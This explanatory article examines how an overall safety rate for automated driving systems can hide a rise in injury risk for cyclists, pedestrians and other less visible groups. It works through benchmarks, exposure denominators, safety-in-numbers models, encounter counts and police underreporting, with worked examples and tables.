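# Measuring whether AI systems shift risk onto less visible or less represented groups

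## What does it mean for an AI system to shift risk onto a group?

Engineers and regulators often judge the safety of an AI system by an overall rate, such as crashes per million miles or errors per thousand scans. This rate is an average over everyone the system affects, so it can improve while some of those people end up in more danger than before. In that case, the system has shifted risk onto them. The shift is hardest to find when those people are few, poorly recorded or difficult for the system to detect.

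Self-driving cars are a good case to learn from because traffic researchers have long studied how to count injuries and what to compare them with. An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does all the driving under set conditions, with no human supervising. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA)'s *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires US companies to report crashes involving such systems. It defines an ADS somewhat more broadly, including prototypes with a safety operator on board and systems that need a human ready to take over.

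On a single trip, an automated car might carry a passenger, follow a van, wait for a woman on a crossing, overtake a cyclist and turn across the path of a motorcycle. The passenger and the van driver have a vehicle body around them, unlike the other three, whom traffic researchers call vulnerable road users. NHTSA's definition of the term covers anyone who is not an occupant of a motor vehicle with more than three wheels, so it includes people in wheelchairs.

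"More danger than before" needs a point of comparison. For automated cars, this benchmark is the crash or injury rate of human drivers, and a fair one is hard to build. The robotaxi company Waymo compares its cars, mile for mile, with human drivers in the areas where it operates, and raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that are never reported to the police. The benchmark also depends heavily on where people drive. In Pennsylvania, deaths per mile are about five times as high on the most dangerous type of road as on the safest, as Koopman and Widen (2024) note in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*.

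The choice of benchmark can also change whether a system counts as shifting risk. Koopman and Widen imagine an automated car that is safer than the average human-driven car only because it has automatic emergency braking, while a human driving the same car would be safer still. They call this a risk subsidy. Pedestrians near such a car could be safer than they are near the average car, but less safe than if a human were driving it.

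### The arithmetic of an average

Divide everyone on the road into groups that do not overlap. For each group g, let r_g be its injury rate, say injuries per million hours spent on the road, and let w_g be its share of all the hours that everyone spends there. The overall rate R is then a weighted sum:

R = sum of w_g × r_g

The weights add up to 1. Suppose car occupants account for 98% of the hours and cyclists for 2%. An increase of 50 injuries per million hours then raises R by 1 if it happens among cyclists and by 49 if it happens among car occupants.

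A group's effect on the total R depends on its weight multiplied by its risk, w_g × r_g, so a small group at very high risk can still account for many of the injuries. The percentage change in R is the sum, over all groups, of each group's percentage change in risk multiplied by its initial share of injuries. If a group starts with a tenth of the injuries, a given percentage change in its risk changes R by a tenth of that percentage, however high the risk is for each of its members.

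When developers test a system on a collection of images, the people who assembled the collection determine how much each group counts toward the overall score, and those weights may not match the world. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (2021) gives an example in which a test set holds 90 items from group A and 10 from group B, and the system gets every A item right and every B item wrong. Its accuracy is 90%. With 99 items from A and one from B, its accuracy would be 99%, even though the system would be no more useful to group B.

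### A risk shift and an unequal gain

In an invented city, human drivers injure 90 car occupants and 10 cyclists over a certain mileage. In that time, car occupants spend 980,000 hours on the road and cyclists spend 20,000. Two automated systems each cover the same mileage among the same people. The example treats injury counts as true long-run rates, since real counts this small could differ by chance alone.

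| | Human drivers | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car occupants injured | 90 | 27 | 27 |
| Cyclists injured | 10 | 15 | 7 |
| Total injured | 100 | 42 | 34 |
| Change in the total | | −58% | −66% |
| Change for cyclists | | +50% | −30% |
| Cyclists' share of injuries | 10% | 36% | 21% |
| Occupant injuries per million hours | 92 | 28 | 28 |
| Cyclist injuries per million hours | 500 | 750 | 350 |

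System A shifts risk, meaning that one group's risk rises above the benchmark while total risk falls or stays level. The increase is hard to see in the total because each group's change is weighted by its share of the original injuries. Occupants had 90% of those injuries, so a 70% reduction for them lowers the total by 63 points, while the extra cyclist injuries raise it by only 5. Cyclist injuries could rise from 10 to 72 and the total would still be lower than before.

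System B produces an unequal gain. Compared with human drivers, it reduces injuries by 30% for cyclists and 70% for occupants, so the cyclists' share of the injuries doubles. Whether that is good enough is a question of values and can't be settled by counting injuries.

System A's behavior matches what Koopman and Widen call risk transfer, where net harm falls but harm to a distinguishable group rises against a relevant baseline. They list groups that might face more harm, including road workers, children, the elderly, people with darker skin and people whose clothing is distinctive of an ethnic group. They quote an example from a researcher named Goodall of an automated vehicle that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants and 100 more pedestrians. In a companion paper, *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), Koopman and Widen imagine total road deaths halving while pedestrian deaths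 double. This is arithmetically possible wherever pedestrians initially make up no more than a quarter of deaths, so it could happen in an ordinary city.

The word "shift" can be slightly misleading because it suggests a direct trade. System A's record does not imply that the car spared an occupant by hitting a cyclist. The two changes may have separate causes, such as quicker braking behind other cars and a detector that performs poorly on bicycles. But a direct trade is also possible. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) describes an automated car in a lane between a large truck and a small car. To minimize expected total harm, the automated car moves away from the truck and towards the small car, because a collision with the small car would be less severe. This puts extra risk on the people in the small car without their consent. The paper also describes a slower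 version, in which a car that leaves more room behind heavy vehicles, again for good reasons, might over time have a disproportionate share of its crashes with smaller and cheaper vehicles.

A designer could find a deliberate trade of this kind by reading the rules that govern the car's behaviour, but often the only way to find an unintended shift is to count outcomes for each group.

### Risk, change and share

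Three quantities in the table are easy to confuse. A cyclist's absolute risk under System B is 350 injuries per million hours, still more than twelve times a car occupant's. That risk is 30% lower than under the benchmark, but cyclists' share of the remaining harm has risen from 10% to 21%. All three figures are correct, so a critic and a defender of System B could each make a convincing case by citing only one.

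Establishing a risk shift requires measuring how a group's risk changed against the benchmark. A high absolute risk may be no higher than what cyclists already faced from human drivers. A growing share of injuries is weaker evidence than it seems, because a group's share rises whenever its injuries fall more slowly than everyone else's. If System B had left the number of cyclist injuries unchanged, cyclists' share would have risen to 27%.

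Shares are still appealing because anyone can calculate them without knowing how far the cars drove, and few operators publish their mileage. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared the mix of crash types in the reports that US companies file with the mix in police-reported human crashes. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up less than half as large a share of crashes among driverless cars as among human drivers. Jang states that such a comparison cannot show whether driverless cars crash more or less often. It can show how the types of crashes differ for every company that files reports.

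In its 2020 report, *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, the European Commission's expert group used more than one of these quantities. It asked that no category of road user face more risk than under the human benchmark, which is a test of change. It also proposed comparing a category's share of deaths with its share of the total time people spend on the road. In the invented city, System B passes the test of change but does worse on the second measure. Calculated with injuries instead of deaths, the ratio of the two shares for cyclists rises from 5 under human drivers to about 10 under System B.

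The overall figure for any group can also hide a shift of risk within it. Under System B, seven cyclists are injured, down from ten. Daytime injuries might have fallen from eight to two while injuries after dark rose from two to five. Cyclists as a whole would then be safer, but risk would have shifted onto those who ride at night, and a table with one row for cyclists would not show this.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, found that a chest X-ray model matched radiologists overall but had wider gaps between groups in how often it missed disease, especially between white men and Black women. A wider gap could mean that the model shifted risk onto some groups, or that it benefited some groups more than others. Telling these apart requires comparing each group's miss rate under the model with its miss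 rate under the radiologists. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, tested a model that was 87% accurate at spotting enlarged hearts. Its accuracy ranged from 80% to 94% across groups identified from patient and image records, but from 61% to 92% across groups found by a clustering algorithm. Some of the groups the algorithm found matched no label in the records.

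### Four ways of being less visible

So far the example has assumed that somebody knows how many cyclists there are, how many get hurt and who they are. In practice, a group can go missing from the data at several points, and what a researcher has to measure depends on where that happens.

A person may be invisible to the sensors. A parked van blocks the view, a radar pulse brings back no echo, or the software loses track of someone it had already detected. Koopman and Widen recount a case in which another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi. The robotaxi braked hard, hit the pedestrian and stopped. It then lost track of the person and pulled over, dragging them underneath. The miss rate, which is the share of people present that a detector fails to detect, measures this kind of invisibility. Calculating it requires an independent record of who was there, usually from human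 annotators, and it must be calculated separately for each group.

Absence from the training data is a different problem, which a better camera would not fix. Koopman and Widen warn that if the training images contain too few people in yellow clothing, the software might not recognise a construction worker in yellow as someone directing traffic, or even as a person. Measuring this problem requires counting the examples of each group in the training set and testing how accuracy for the group changes with the mix. *Representation Matters* (2021) models that relationship and finds that, if extra data are equally valuable within every group, the mix with the lowest error for the whole population contains a larger share of the minority than the population does. The likely reason is diminishing returns, since the thousandth image of a common group improves a model less than the tenth image of a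 rare one. To that extent, improving the data for a small group need not reduce overall accuracy.

Some injuries are also missing from the official record. *What is counted counts*, a study of San Francisco for 2013 to 2015, matched hospital records against police records. Only 34% of injured cyclists in the hospital files had a matching police record, compared with 61% of pedestrians and 38% of people in motor vehicles. Injuries to people inside vehicles are therefore not always better recorded than injuries to people outside them. Researchers find these gaps by linking two sources that recorded the same injuries independently. Testing a detector would not reveal them.

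A group can also be missing from exposure data, the figures on how much people travel. In the System A example, 15 cyclists were injured. If cycling had meanwhile grown from 20,000 hours to 30,000, the injury rate would still be 500 per million hours and no risk would have shifted. Without a count of cyclists, nobody could tell whether risk had shifted or cycling had grown. Even for cars the figures are coarse. Waymo says the human mileage data it uses to adjust its benchmark for location are annual averages, so it cannot adjust for time of day. To measure walking and cycling, someone has to count people or ask them in a travel survey.

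One group can face all of these problems at once. For example, a road worker on a night shift is in poor light, and the training images may include few people dressed like that or standing where the worker stands. An employer might record an injury as a workplace accident rather than a traffic accident, and probably no agency counts the hours that such workers spend beside moving cars. Measuring the miss rate at night would reveal the detection problem but not the unrecorded injuries. Hospital files might reveal those injuries, but calculating an injury rate would also require the hours. Missing injuries make a group look safer than it is, while missing hours make it look more endangered, so the two errors can offset each other and produce a rate that seems ordinary.

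## What should injuries to pedestrians and cyclists be divided by?

Researchers turn a count of injuries into a rate by dividing it by a measure of exposure. Traffic researchers mostly agree that exposure should capture the number of opportunities for a crash, but in practice they measure different things. The US Federal Highway Administration's (FHWA) *Chapter 2. Definitions and Concepts* lists ten measures from studies of walking and cycling, including an area's population, the number of lanes people cross and the product of pedestrian and vehicle flows. Researchers also disagree about whether someone is exposed at all while walking on a pavement separated from traffic or crossing a street with no cars on it.

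This problem did not arise in the invented city because both systems drove the same mileage among the same people. A real fleet may drive on different streets and at different hours from the human drivers in its benchmark, and may pass far fewer cyclists. Whether the fleet seems to shift risk then depends partly on what the injuries are divided by.

### Residents, trips, distance and hours

Population is the easiest denominator to get, because a census supplies it. Injuries per resident show the size of the health problem in a place, but not how dangerous it is to walk or cycle there, since many residents may do neither. In *Injury and fatality risks for child pedestrians and cyclists on public roads*, Swedler, Ali and colleagues (2024) found that US children had lower pedestrian injury rates per 100,000 people than adults in their twenties and thirties. This could mean that children are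 safer when they walk, or only that they walk less near traffic.

Dividing deaths by the number of residents instead of the number of trips can hide a large difference in risk. *Safety in numbers* (Jacobsen, 2003) cites 1.9 pedestrian and cyclist deaths per 100,000 residents in the Netherlands and 2.1 in the United States. But the Dutch made 46% of their trips on foot or by bicycle, while Americans made only 6% of theirs that way. If people in both countries made about the same number of trips overall, a walking or cycling trip was about eight times as deadly in the United States.

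Changing the denominator can also reverse a ranking. *Cyclist crash rates and risk factors in a prospective cohort* (Branion-Calles, Götschi et al., 2020) reports four cyclist deaths a year in Antwerp and four in Rome. Antwerp has about a fifth of Rome's population, so its death rate per resident was about five times as high. But people in Antwerp cycled more than three times as far in total, so Rome had more deaths per billion kilometres, 41 compared with 13. Chance could explain some of the gap because there were so few deaths, and the Rome figure covers only one year.

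Dividing by trips comes closer to the choice a traveller makes about how to get to work or the shops. Trip counts come from travel surveys, in which people write down their journeys. Jacobsen points out that these surveys can miss very short walks, such as a child crossing the street. A trip can also be 300 metres or 300 kilometres long, so a rate per trip mixes very different amounts of time in traffic.

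Dividing by distance solves that problem but creates another, because cars cover much of their distance on roads where nobody walks or cycles. *Do the Health Benefits of Cycling Outweigh the Risks?* reports about 5.5 times as many deaths per kilometre by bicycle as by car in the Netherlands. According to the paper, this ratio probably exaggerates the difference for short trips, since motorways carry 25% of the kilometres driven in Europe but account for 8% of traffic deaths. In France, a cyclist's risk of death was about 1.5 times a car occupant's, both per trip and per hour, according to *The role of safety in modal choice and shift*. The two countries differ in other ways, so the choice of denominator may not explain the whole gap between these ratios.

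Dividing injuries by hours travelled measures how dangerous it is to spend time travelling by a particular mode. Mindell, Leslie and Wardlaw (2012), in *Exposure-Based, ‘Like-for-Like’ Assessment of Road Safety by Travel Mode*, prefer hours for comparing modes with different speeds, partly because people in many countries travel for about an hour a day however they get around. In their data for men in England in 2007–2009, the comparison between modes depends a lot on whether injuries are divided by hours or by something else.

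| Men in England, 2007–2009 | Driving | Cycling | Walking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1,930 | 294 | 1,288 |
| Deaths per billion km | 3.8 | 37 | 61 |
| Deaths per million hours | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.26 |

Driving has the most deaths per male resident because it has the most deaths overall. Walking has the most deaths per kilometre and cycling the most per hour, so each mode is the worst on one of the three measures. The figures for walking and cycling include falls on the highway, but excluding those falls would not change which mode is worst on any measure.

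The hourly figures are each rate per kilometre multiplied by an average speed, which was 4.2 km/h for walking, 12.2 for cycling and 39 for driving. For cycling, 37 deaths per billion kilometres times 12.2 kilometres per hour gives 451 deaths per billion hours, or 0.45 per million. Mindell and colleagues had to use the same speeds at every age, so they probably overstate the hourly risk of older cyclists, who tend to ride more slowly. Even so, whether cycling or driving was deadlier depended on age, which the averages don't show. Among men aged 17 to 20, driving was more than five times as deadly per hour as cycling, while among men over 70, cycling was about nine times as deadly as driving.

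The distances came from the National Travel Survey, which interviews 15,000 British households a year and asks people to keep a travel diary for a week. The government also counts traffic at the roadside, by hand and with automatic counters, and Mindell and colleagues report that the two estimates of cycling agreed to within 10%. Both leave out paths that motor vehicles cannot use. A counter records how many people pass a point, but not usually who they are or how far they are going. Phone apps can trace whole routes, but only for people who choose to record them, who may ride differently from others.

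A more direct method is to follow the same people and ask about both their travel and their crashes. Branion-Calles and colleagues sent 4,180 cyclists in seven European cities a questionnaire every 13 days. The cyclists reported 535 crashes, and the rate per hour of cycling was 6.7 times as high in London as in Örebro, Sweden. The researchers also estimated each participant's cycling hours, so they could compare groups that census and police files do not distinguish. For example, they found that infrequent cyclists had a higher crash risk. The study is limited because most participants were volunteers and the survey counted only days with at least ten continuous minutes of cycling.

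Such studies are rare, and *Under-Reporting bicycle Accidents to Police in the COST TU1101 International Survey* (Shinar, Valero-Mora and colleagues) describes the denominators for cycling as less reliable than those for motor traffic. The injury counts are incomplete too, so both the numerator and the denominator of a cyclist injury rate can be wrong.

### What injuries per vehicle mile measure

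Operators of automated cars know exactly how far their cars have driven, so they usually divide injuries by vehicle miles. The result measures the burden a fleet imposes, meaning how many people it injures per mile. A city needs this figure when deciding how much traffic to allow.

The measured burden also depends on the unit of travel. According to *Pedestrian injuries in collisions with pedal cycles*, bicycles and motor vehicles in England were almost equally dangerous to pedestrians per mile, with 25.7 and 25.2 pedestrians killed or seriously injured per billion miles. Per million hours, the figures were 0.22 for bicycles and 0.59 for cars and vans, which travel farther in an hour. Injuries can also be divided by the distance passengers travel. *Traveling by Bus Instead of Car on Urban Major Roads* found that, on ten routes, cars injured 4.1 times as many pedestrians and 5.3 times as many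 cyclists per passenger-kilometre as buses. For a robotaxi, this rate would include people hit while it drives empty between passengers but leave those miles out of the denominator.

None of these figures gives the risk to a cyclist who meets the car, because injuries per vehicle mile are the product of two quantities:

injuries per mile = encounters per mile × injuries per encounter

An encounter is one occasion on which a vehicle and another road user come close enough to affect each other. How often encounters happen depends mostly on where and when the fleet drives, while how often they lead to injury depends on how well it drives and how difficult the encounters are. If an operator compares its automated fleet in a suburb where few people cycle with human drivers in the city centre, the fleet will probably encounter cyclists less often, regardless of how well it drives.

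| | Human drivers, centre | Automated fleet, suburb |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven | 100 million | 100 million |
| Encounters with cyclists per mile | 2 | 0.2 |
| Total encounters | 200 million | 20 million |
| Cyclists injured | 20 | 6 |
| Injuries per million miles | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Injuries per million encounters | 0.10 | 0.30 |

The fleet looks 70% safer for cyclists per mile but is three times as dangerous per encounter. This result can arise without manipulation, since a company might well start on streets that are easy to drive. A fleet that began in the busy centre could look dangerous per mile even if it handled each cyclist well.

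It would still be too early to conclude that the suburban fleet drives badly, because human drivers may also injure more cyclists per encounter in the suburb than in the centre, as many studies suggest.

### Safety in numbers

Researchers commonly model injuries to cyclists in collisions with motor vehicles as

I = a × C^b × V^c

Here I is the expected number of injuries, C is the number of cyclists, V is the volume of motor traffic and a is a constant for other features of the place. The same formula applies to pedestrians. If b is 1, twice as many cyclists means twice as many injuries, and each cyclist's risk stays the same. If b is below 1, injuries grow more slowly than the number of cyclists. Each cyclist's risk is I divided by C, which is proportional to C^(b−1), so it falls as cycling becomes more common, an effect researchers call safety in numbers.

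Jacobsen fitted a simpler version, without V, to data on walking and cycling in 68 Californian cities, 47 Danish towns and several European countries. Most of the exponents were between 0.3 and 0.6, and Jacobsen summarised them as roughly 0.4. At that value, a town where walking doubles would have 2^0.4 = 1.32 times as many injuries, and each walker's risk would fall by 34%. The results over time varied much more. For cycling in the Netherlands from 1980 to 1998 the exponent was −1.9, so deaths fell as cycling grew, while for Britain from 1984 to 1999 it was 1.5.

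Jacobsen argued that drivers take more care when they see or expect people walking and cycling. He reasoned that road layouts, laws and customs change too slowly to explain rapid swings in risk, and that pedestrians seem unlikely to become more careful when there are more of them.

One objection to Jacobsen's graphs is that they plot injuries per kilometre against kilometres per resident, so distance travelled appears on both axes. If a survey overstates cycling in one town, the town appears to have both more cycling and fewer injuries per kilometre. Random errors of this kind can produce a downward curve even if cycling has no effect on risk. For this reason, Elvik and Bjørnskau (2017) excluded studies that used Jacobsen's model from their meta-analysis, *Safety-in-numbers*, and required studies to measure motor traffic as well. Fifteen of the 26 studies they found qualified. The pooled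 exponents were 0.43 for cyclists, 0.51 for pedestrians and 0.50 for motor vehicles. An update by Elvik and Goel (2019) put all three close to 0.40, though individual studies varied widely.

If the exponent for motor vehicles is 0.5, injuries double when traffic on a street quadruples and the number of cyclists stays the same. Injuries per vehicle mile then fall by half, so a fleet operator could correctly report a falling injury rate even though the risk to each cyclist has doubled.

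The cause of this well-established pattern is uncertain. Bhatia and Wier (2011), in *‘Safety in Numbers’ re‐examined*, argue that too little evidence supports any particular mechanism and urge caution in basing policy on the pattern. Good cycle lanes could both attract cyclists and protect them. Cyclists in hostile traffic may also differ from those on quiet streets, because only people who tolerate the danger ride there. Elvik and Bjørnskau say that no study has adequately controlled for both of these possibilities, although the exponents were no closer to 1 in studies that controlled for more factors. *Cycling injury risk in London* adds a physical explanation, that each cyclist may be less exposed to passing cars when more cyclists are on the road.

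Following places over time is a stronger test than comparing different places once. *Contextualising Safety in Numbers* (Aldred, Goel and colleagues, 2017) followed 202 areas of Britain, using census figures on commuting and police figures on deaths and serious injuries. Between 1991 and 2001, the exponent linking the change in cycle commuters to the change in cyclist casualties was 0.33 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.56). For the following decade it was 0.79 (0.50 to 1.08). The second interval includes 1, so casualties may have changed in proportion to the number of cycle commuters. Even these results cannot show whether more cycling made the roads safer or safer roads led more people to cycle.

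Safety in numbers did not protect British cyclists as a group. From 2001 to 2011, the number of people killed or seriously injured on the roads fell by 39%, while cyclist casualties per cycle commuter rose by about 4%. Measured against 2001, that was a risk shift, and it happened without any automated cars. One reason was that cycling tended to grow in areas that were already more dangerous for cyclists.

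Whether the suburban fleet appears safer than human drivers depends on the exponent b. Suppose the centre has ten times as many cyclists as the suburb but the same motor traffic. With b at 0.43, human drivers covering the same mileage in the suburb would injure 20 × 0.1^0.43 cyclists, or about 7.4. The automated fleet injured 6, so it would be about 19% safer than human drivers, instead of 70% safer or three times as dangerous. With b at 0.79, human drivers would injure only about 3.2, and the fleet's 6 would be nearly twice as many. The fleet goes from safer to more dangerous than human drivers when b rises above about 0.52, which is well within the range of published estimates. Measuring human drivers in the same suburb would be much more reliable than correcting the benchmark from the centre with a formula.

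Whether the curve applies to automated cars depends on its cause, which is disputed. If the curve exists because human drivers forget to look for cyclists where they rarely see any, an automated car that always scans for them might have its greatest advantage over human drivers on those streets. But a detector trained on few examples of cyclists could also miss them, as those drivers do. If the curve exists because cyclists in a group shield each other, it should apply to automated cars too.

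### When people stop walking or cycling

Injuries to cyclists also fall when fewer people cycle. NHTSA warns that a junction with few bicycle crashes may be one that people avoid because it is dangerous or feels dangerous, and that most parts of the United States lack the exposure data needed to tell. For example, suppose ten cyclists a year are injured on a street, and then half the cyclists stop using it. If injuries scale with the number of cyclists raised to the power of 0.43, they fall by 26%, to about 7.4 a year, but the risk to each remaining cyclist rises by 48%.

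A rate per cyclist would reveal the problem in that example, but it can also mislead when the mix of riders changes, as Elvik and Bjørnskau's point about who cycles in heavy traffic suggests. If parents with children and older people stop cycling first, the remaining riders may be quicker and more experienced, and the average risk could fall even though the street is no safer for anyone. Injury statistics would also miss the loss to people who gave up cycling.

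Britain after 1983 may be an example of this. Average speeds in built-up areas rose from 45 km/h in 1981 to 53 km/h in 1997, and from 1984 people cycled less. Jacobsen considers the decline in cycling a plausible response to faster and more aggressive driving. The exponent of 1.5 for those years means deaths fell faster than distance cycled, so deaths per kilometre also fell. Better emergency care could also have contributed to that, and the data cannot isolate its effect.

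An automated fleet could discourage people from walking and cycling if they find its cars unpredictable, or get them walking and cycling again if the cars reliably give way. To find out, a city would need counts of pedestrians and cyclists from before the fleet arrived, preferably by age, and similar counts from streets without the fleet. It would also have to ask residents about the trips they no longer make, because the counts leave out people who stay home.

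### Inferring exposure from crashes

Where nobody has measured travel, researchers sometimes estimate it from crash records. This method, called quasi-induced exposure, uses crashes between two vehicles in which only one driver was at fault. It treats the other vehicle as if it had been picked at random from the passing traffic. If vans make up 10% of the vehicles that other drivers hit, researchers infer that vans make up about 10% of the traffic. If vans also make up 15% of the vehicles at fault, they cause crashes at about 1.5 times the average rate. The method is attractive for studies of driverless cars because it requires no mileage data from the operator.

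This method assumes that the vehicles not at fault in crashes are a random sample of those on the road at that time and place. The assumption fails if some vehicles are better at getting out of the way, if police misjudge who was at fault, or if an automated car brakes in a way that makes other drivers more likely to hit it.

Quasi-induced exposure fails most seriously for road users whom drivers overlook. Suppose motorcycles make up 2% of traffic, but drivers fail to notice them and hit them twice as often as they hit other vehicles. Motorcycles will then make up about 4% of the vehicles struck, so the method will estimate their share of traffic at about 4%. Dividing the number of times each group was struck by this estimate gives every group the same rate, which hides the extra danger to motorcycles. The method can compare how often different vehicles cause crashes, but it cannot show that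 a system puts a hard-to-see group in more danger.

### Counting encounters

An encounter comes closest to what researchers mean by an opportunity for a crash. Elvik (2014), in *Towards a general theory of the relationship between exposure and risk*, proposed defining exposure as countable events, each limited in time and place, that demand a road user's attention and could become an accident. Risk is then the share of those events that end in an accident. A later paper, *Some implications of an event based definition of exposure*, concludes from this definition that people can be expected to learn from repeated events, so risk per event normally falls as events become more common. This learning would be one cause of safety in numbers.

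Until recently, researchers mostly had to estimate such events. *Elementary units of exposure* shows how to derive them from ordinary traffic volumes, for example by calculating how often two vehicles would arrive at a junction at nearly the same moment. In *Event-based road safety assessment*, Bulla-Cruz, Laureshyn and Lyons (2020) divided the number of traffic conflicts at a roundabout by the number of encounters.

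An automated car could count encounters directly, because it has to track the people around it to drive. Its logs could record how close each cyclist came, how fast the car and the cyclist were moving, and whether it was dark or raining. An analyst could then compare injuries, or sudden braking, per thousand encounters with cyclists by day and by night, or with pedestrians at crossings and away from them. The suburban fleet would no longer look safer just because it drives where few people cycle. If cycling increased after the fleet arrived, the denominator would increase too.

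However, a car cannot log an encounter with someone it never detected, so the groups it misses most often would also have the most incomplete encounter counts. Their injury rate per encounter would look too high if their injuries were recorded. The operator might also conclude that its cars rarely meet such people. To find missed encounters, human annotators could check a sample of the raw recordings, or a city could compare the logs with footage from roadside cameras.

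Bjørnskau and Ingebrigtsen (2015) raise a more basic objection. They accept that events are the best measure in theory, but warn that dividing by them can remove important causes of accidents from the comparison. A cautious car might wait for a cyclist to pass before pulling out, and so avoid an encounter that a hastier car would have had. Injuries per encounter would not reflect this benefit. The cautious car could even look worse if its remaining encounters are the ones that were hardest to avoid. An analyst would therefore need encounters per mile as well as injuries per encounter, and the same definition of an encounter for every fleet.

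Crash reports under the Standing General Order (SGO) cannot supply the denominator, because they leave out the far more common encounters in which a car and a cyclist pass each other safely. It is unclear whether any operator publishes encounter counts by type of road user. Even with such counts, a comparison would need the same figures for human drivers on the same streets, which someone would have to collect with roadside cameras or sensors on ordinary cars.

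## Whose injuries are missing from the crash records?

The injury count in a crash rate usually comes from police reports. If the police never hear about half the cyclists whom human drivers injure, human drivers seem to injure half as many cyclists as they really do, and any automated fleet compared with them looks worse than it should. Underreporting, the share of injuries missing from the record, also differs between groups of road users, so a benchmark can be about right for all road users combined but badly wrong for cyclists.

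### From the street to the database

*Uncovering how transport access reduces deprivation* lists three ways an injury can go missing from the British crash data: nobody reports the collision, the police hear of it but do not enter it in the national system, or the entry is excluded because it contains errors.

Whether people report a crash to the police depends partly on whether they need a record of it. *What is counted counts* suggests that even minor injuries to people in cars get recorded partly because insurers may ask for a police report before they pay for car damage or a sore neck. A cyclist who slips on ice has no such reason to call the police. The same study suggests that fear or mistrust of the police keeps some people from reporting, probably more often in immigrant communities and communities of colour. Until recently, Toronto also had only two collision reporting centres, both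 in the suburbs, which made reporting especially difficult for cyclists and pedestrians.

Reporting rules can also keep injuries out of the records. Toronto police generally attend a collision only when a vehicle is involved, according to an article published by York University, and after 2018 they limited their attendance at cycling collisions to deaths and serious injuries. In the United States, most states set a minimum amount of damage for reporting a crash without injury, from $300 in Arizona to $3,000 in Hawaii and Vermont. If a cyclist seems unhurt at the scene and the car has only a scratch, there may be no report, even if a doctor finds a fracture the next day.

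Even when an injury reaches the database, the victim's ethnicity or the injury's severity may be recorded wrongly. Among people who appeared in both police and hospital files in San Francisco, the police recorded 16% as Hispanic and the hospital 20%. Patients can often state their own ethnicity, while officers judge it by eye. Of the non-fatal injuries that doctors classed as critical, officers rated more than 30% as non-severe.

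### Comparing police and hospital files

The most informative way to find missing injuries is record linkage, which means matching entries in two files that describe the same person in the same crash. San Francisco's health department did this for 2013 to 2015. It compared the sound of names, dates of birth, sex, travel mode and streets, and required the hospital arrival to fall within a day of the crash. Its software gave more weight to agreement on rare values, such as an unusual surname, because records that share one are more likely to belong to the same person.

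The police file listed 11,403 injured people and the hospital file 10,223, but only 4,415 were in both. Among the hospital patients, 61% of pedestrians had a matching police record, compared with 54% of motorcyclists, 38% of people in motor vehicles and 34% of cyclists.

Severity explains some of these differences, because the police are more likely to attend a serious crash. Motorcyclists had a fairly high match rate largely because their injuries were severe. Compared with pedestrians, the odds of a match after adjustment for severity were 33% lower for motorcyclists, 47% lower for people in motor vehicles and 63% lower for cyclists. Even among critically injured patients, a quarter had no police record.

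Patients who appeared only in the hospital file were more often cyclists, male, and Black or Hispanic than people who appeared only in the police file. About 60% of the hospital-only group were non-white, compared with 55% of the police-only group. That difference is modest, but Black residents are already overrepresented among severely injured people. The San Francisco Department of Public Health's *San Francisco Severe Traffic Injury Trends* (2024) found that they made up about 14% of severely injured people in hospital data for 2015 to 2022, but less than 5% of the city's population.

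The match rates only approximate police coverage. The hospital file came from the city's main trauma centre, so it left out many people with lighter injuries who went elsewhere. The California Highway Patrol, not the city police, records crashes on the city's freeways, so patients from those crashes could not match a city police report. Few cyclists or pedestrians are on freeways, so this probably lowered the match rate much more for people in cars. The real gap between cyclists (34%) and car occupants (38%) was therefore probably wider than these rates suggest.

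Björnstig, Bylund and Björnstig (2017), in *Vehicle-related injuries in and around a medium sized Swedish City*, found a much wider gap. They used records from the only hospital treating acute injuries around Umeå, and estimated that these records missed less than 5% of vehicle-related injuries. In 2013, the police file included 148 of the 242 car occupants injured on public roads (61%), but only 33 of the 420 cyclists (8%). The published figure for pedestrians is 59%, but it is not quite comparable because it also counts people hurt away from public roads.

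Underreporting can also change over time, which can distort comparisons of a city before and after driverless cars arrive. In San Francisco, police counts of severely injured motorcyclists fell from 45 in 2015 to 28 in 2022, while the hospital's count rose from 110 to 141. The two sources define a severe injury differently, and the hospital's figures include freeway crashes, but those differences existed throughout. An analyst with only the police data would have concluded that fewer motorcyclists were being severely injured, even though the hospital was treating more of them.

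### Many injured cyclists never hit a car

Multiplying the police count of cyclists by twelve, based on the 8% from Umeå, would be a serious mistake in a comparison with automated cars. Only 29 of the 580 injured cyclists in the hospital's files, or 5%, had collided with a four-wheeled motor vehicle. Ice contributed to three times as many injuries, and others followed a pothole, a loose surface or a collision with another bicycle. The police recorded 33 injured cyclists in all, and the 8% doesn't show whether they knew about nearly every collision with a car or only a few.

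Macpherson, Zagorski and colleagues, in *Comparison of the number of pedestrian and cyclist injuries*, counted 2,299 hospital admissions of cyclists in Toronto from 2016 to 2021. In the same period, the police recorded 233 cyclists as killed or seriously injured, or 10% of the hospital count. But 1,856 of the admissions followed crashes that did not involve a motor vehicle, and the police count was 53% of the remaining 443. For emergency department visits, the corresponding percentages were 8% for all cyclists and 59% for those in collisions with motor vehicles.

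The researchers could not link the police and hospital files, so these figures are ratios of two totals. Some people in the police count may not have gone to any of the hospitals, so the share of patients known to the police could be lower than 59%. The hospital data also covered only residents of Toronto and nearby suburbs, while the police data included visitors.

In France, the police recorded about 34% of cyclists injured in collisions with motor vehicles but only about 2% of those injured in crashes involving just a bicycle, according to estimates cited in *The injury epidemiology of cyclists based on a road trauma registry* (Amoros, Chiron and colleagues, 2011).

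| Police coverage of injuries in medical records | All cyclists | Cyclists in collisions with motor vehicles | Pedestrians | People in cars or other motor vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, 2013–2015 | 34% | – | 61% | 38% |
| Toronto, 2016–2021 (emergency visits) | 8% | 59% | 54% | – |
| Umeå, 2013 | 8% | – | 59% | 61% |
| France | – | 34% | – | – |

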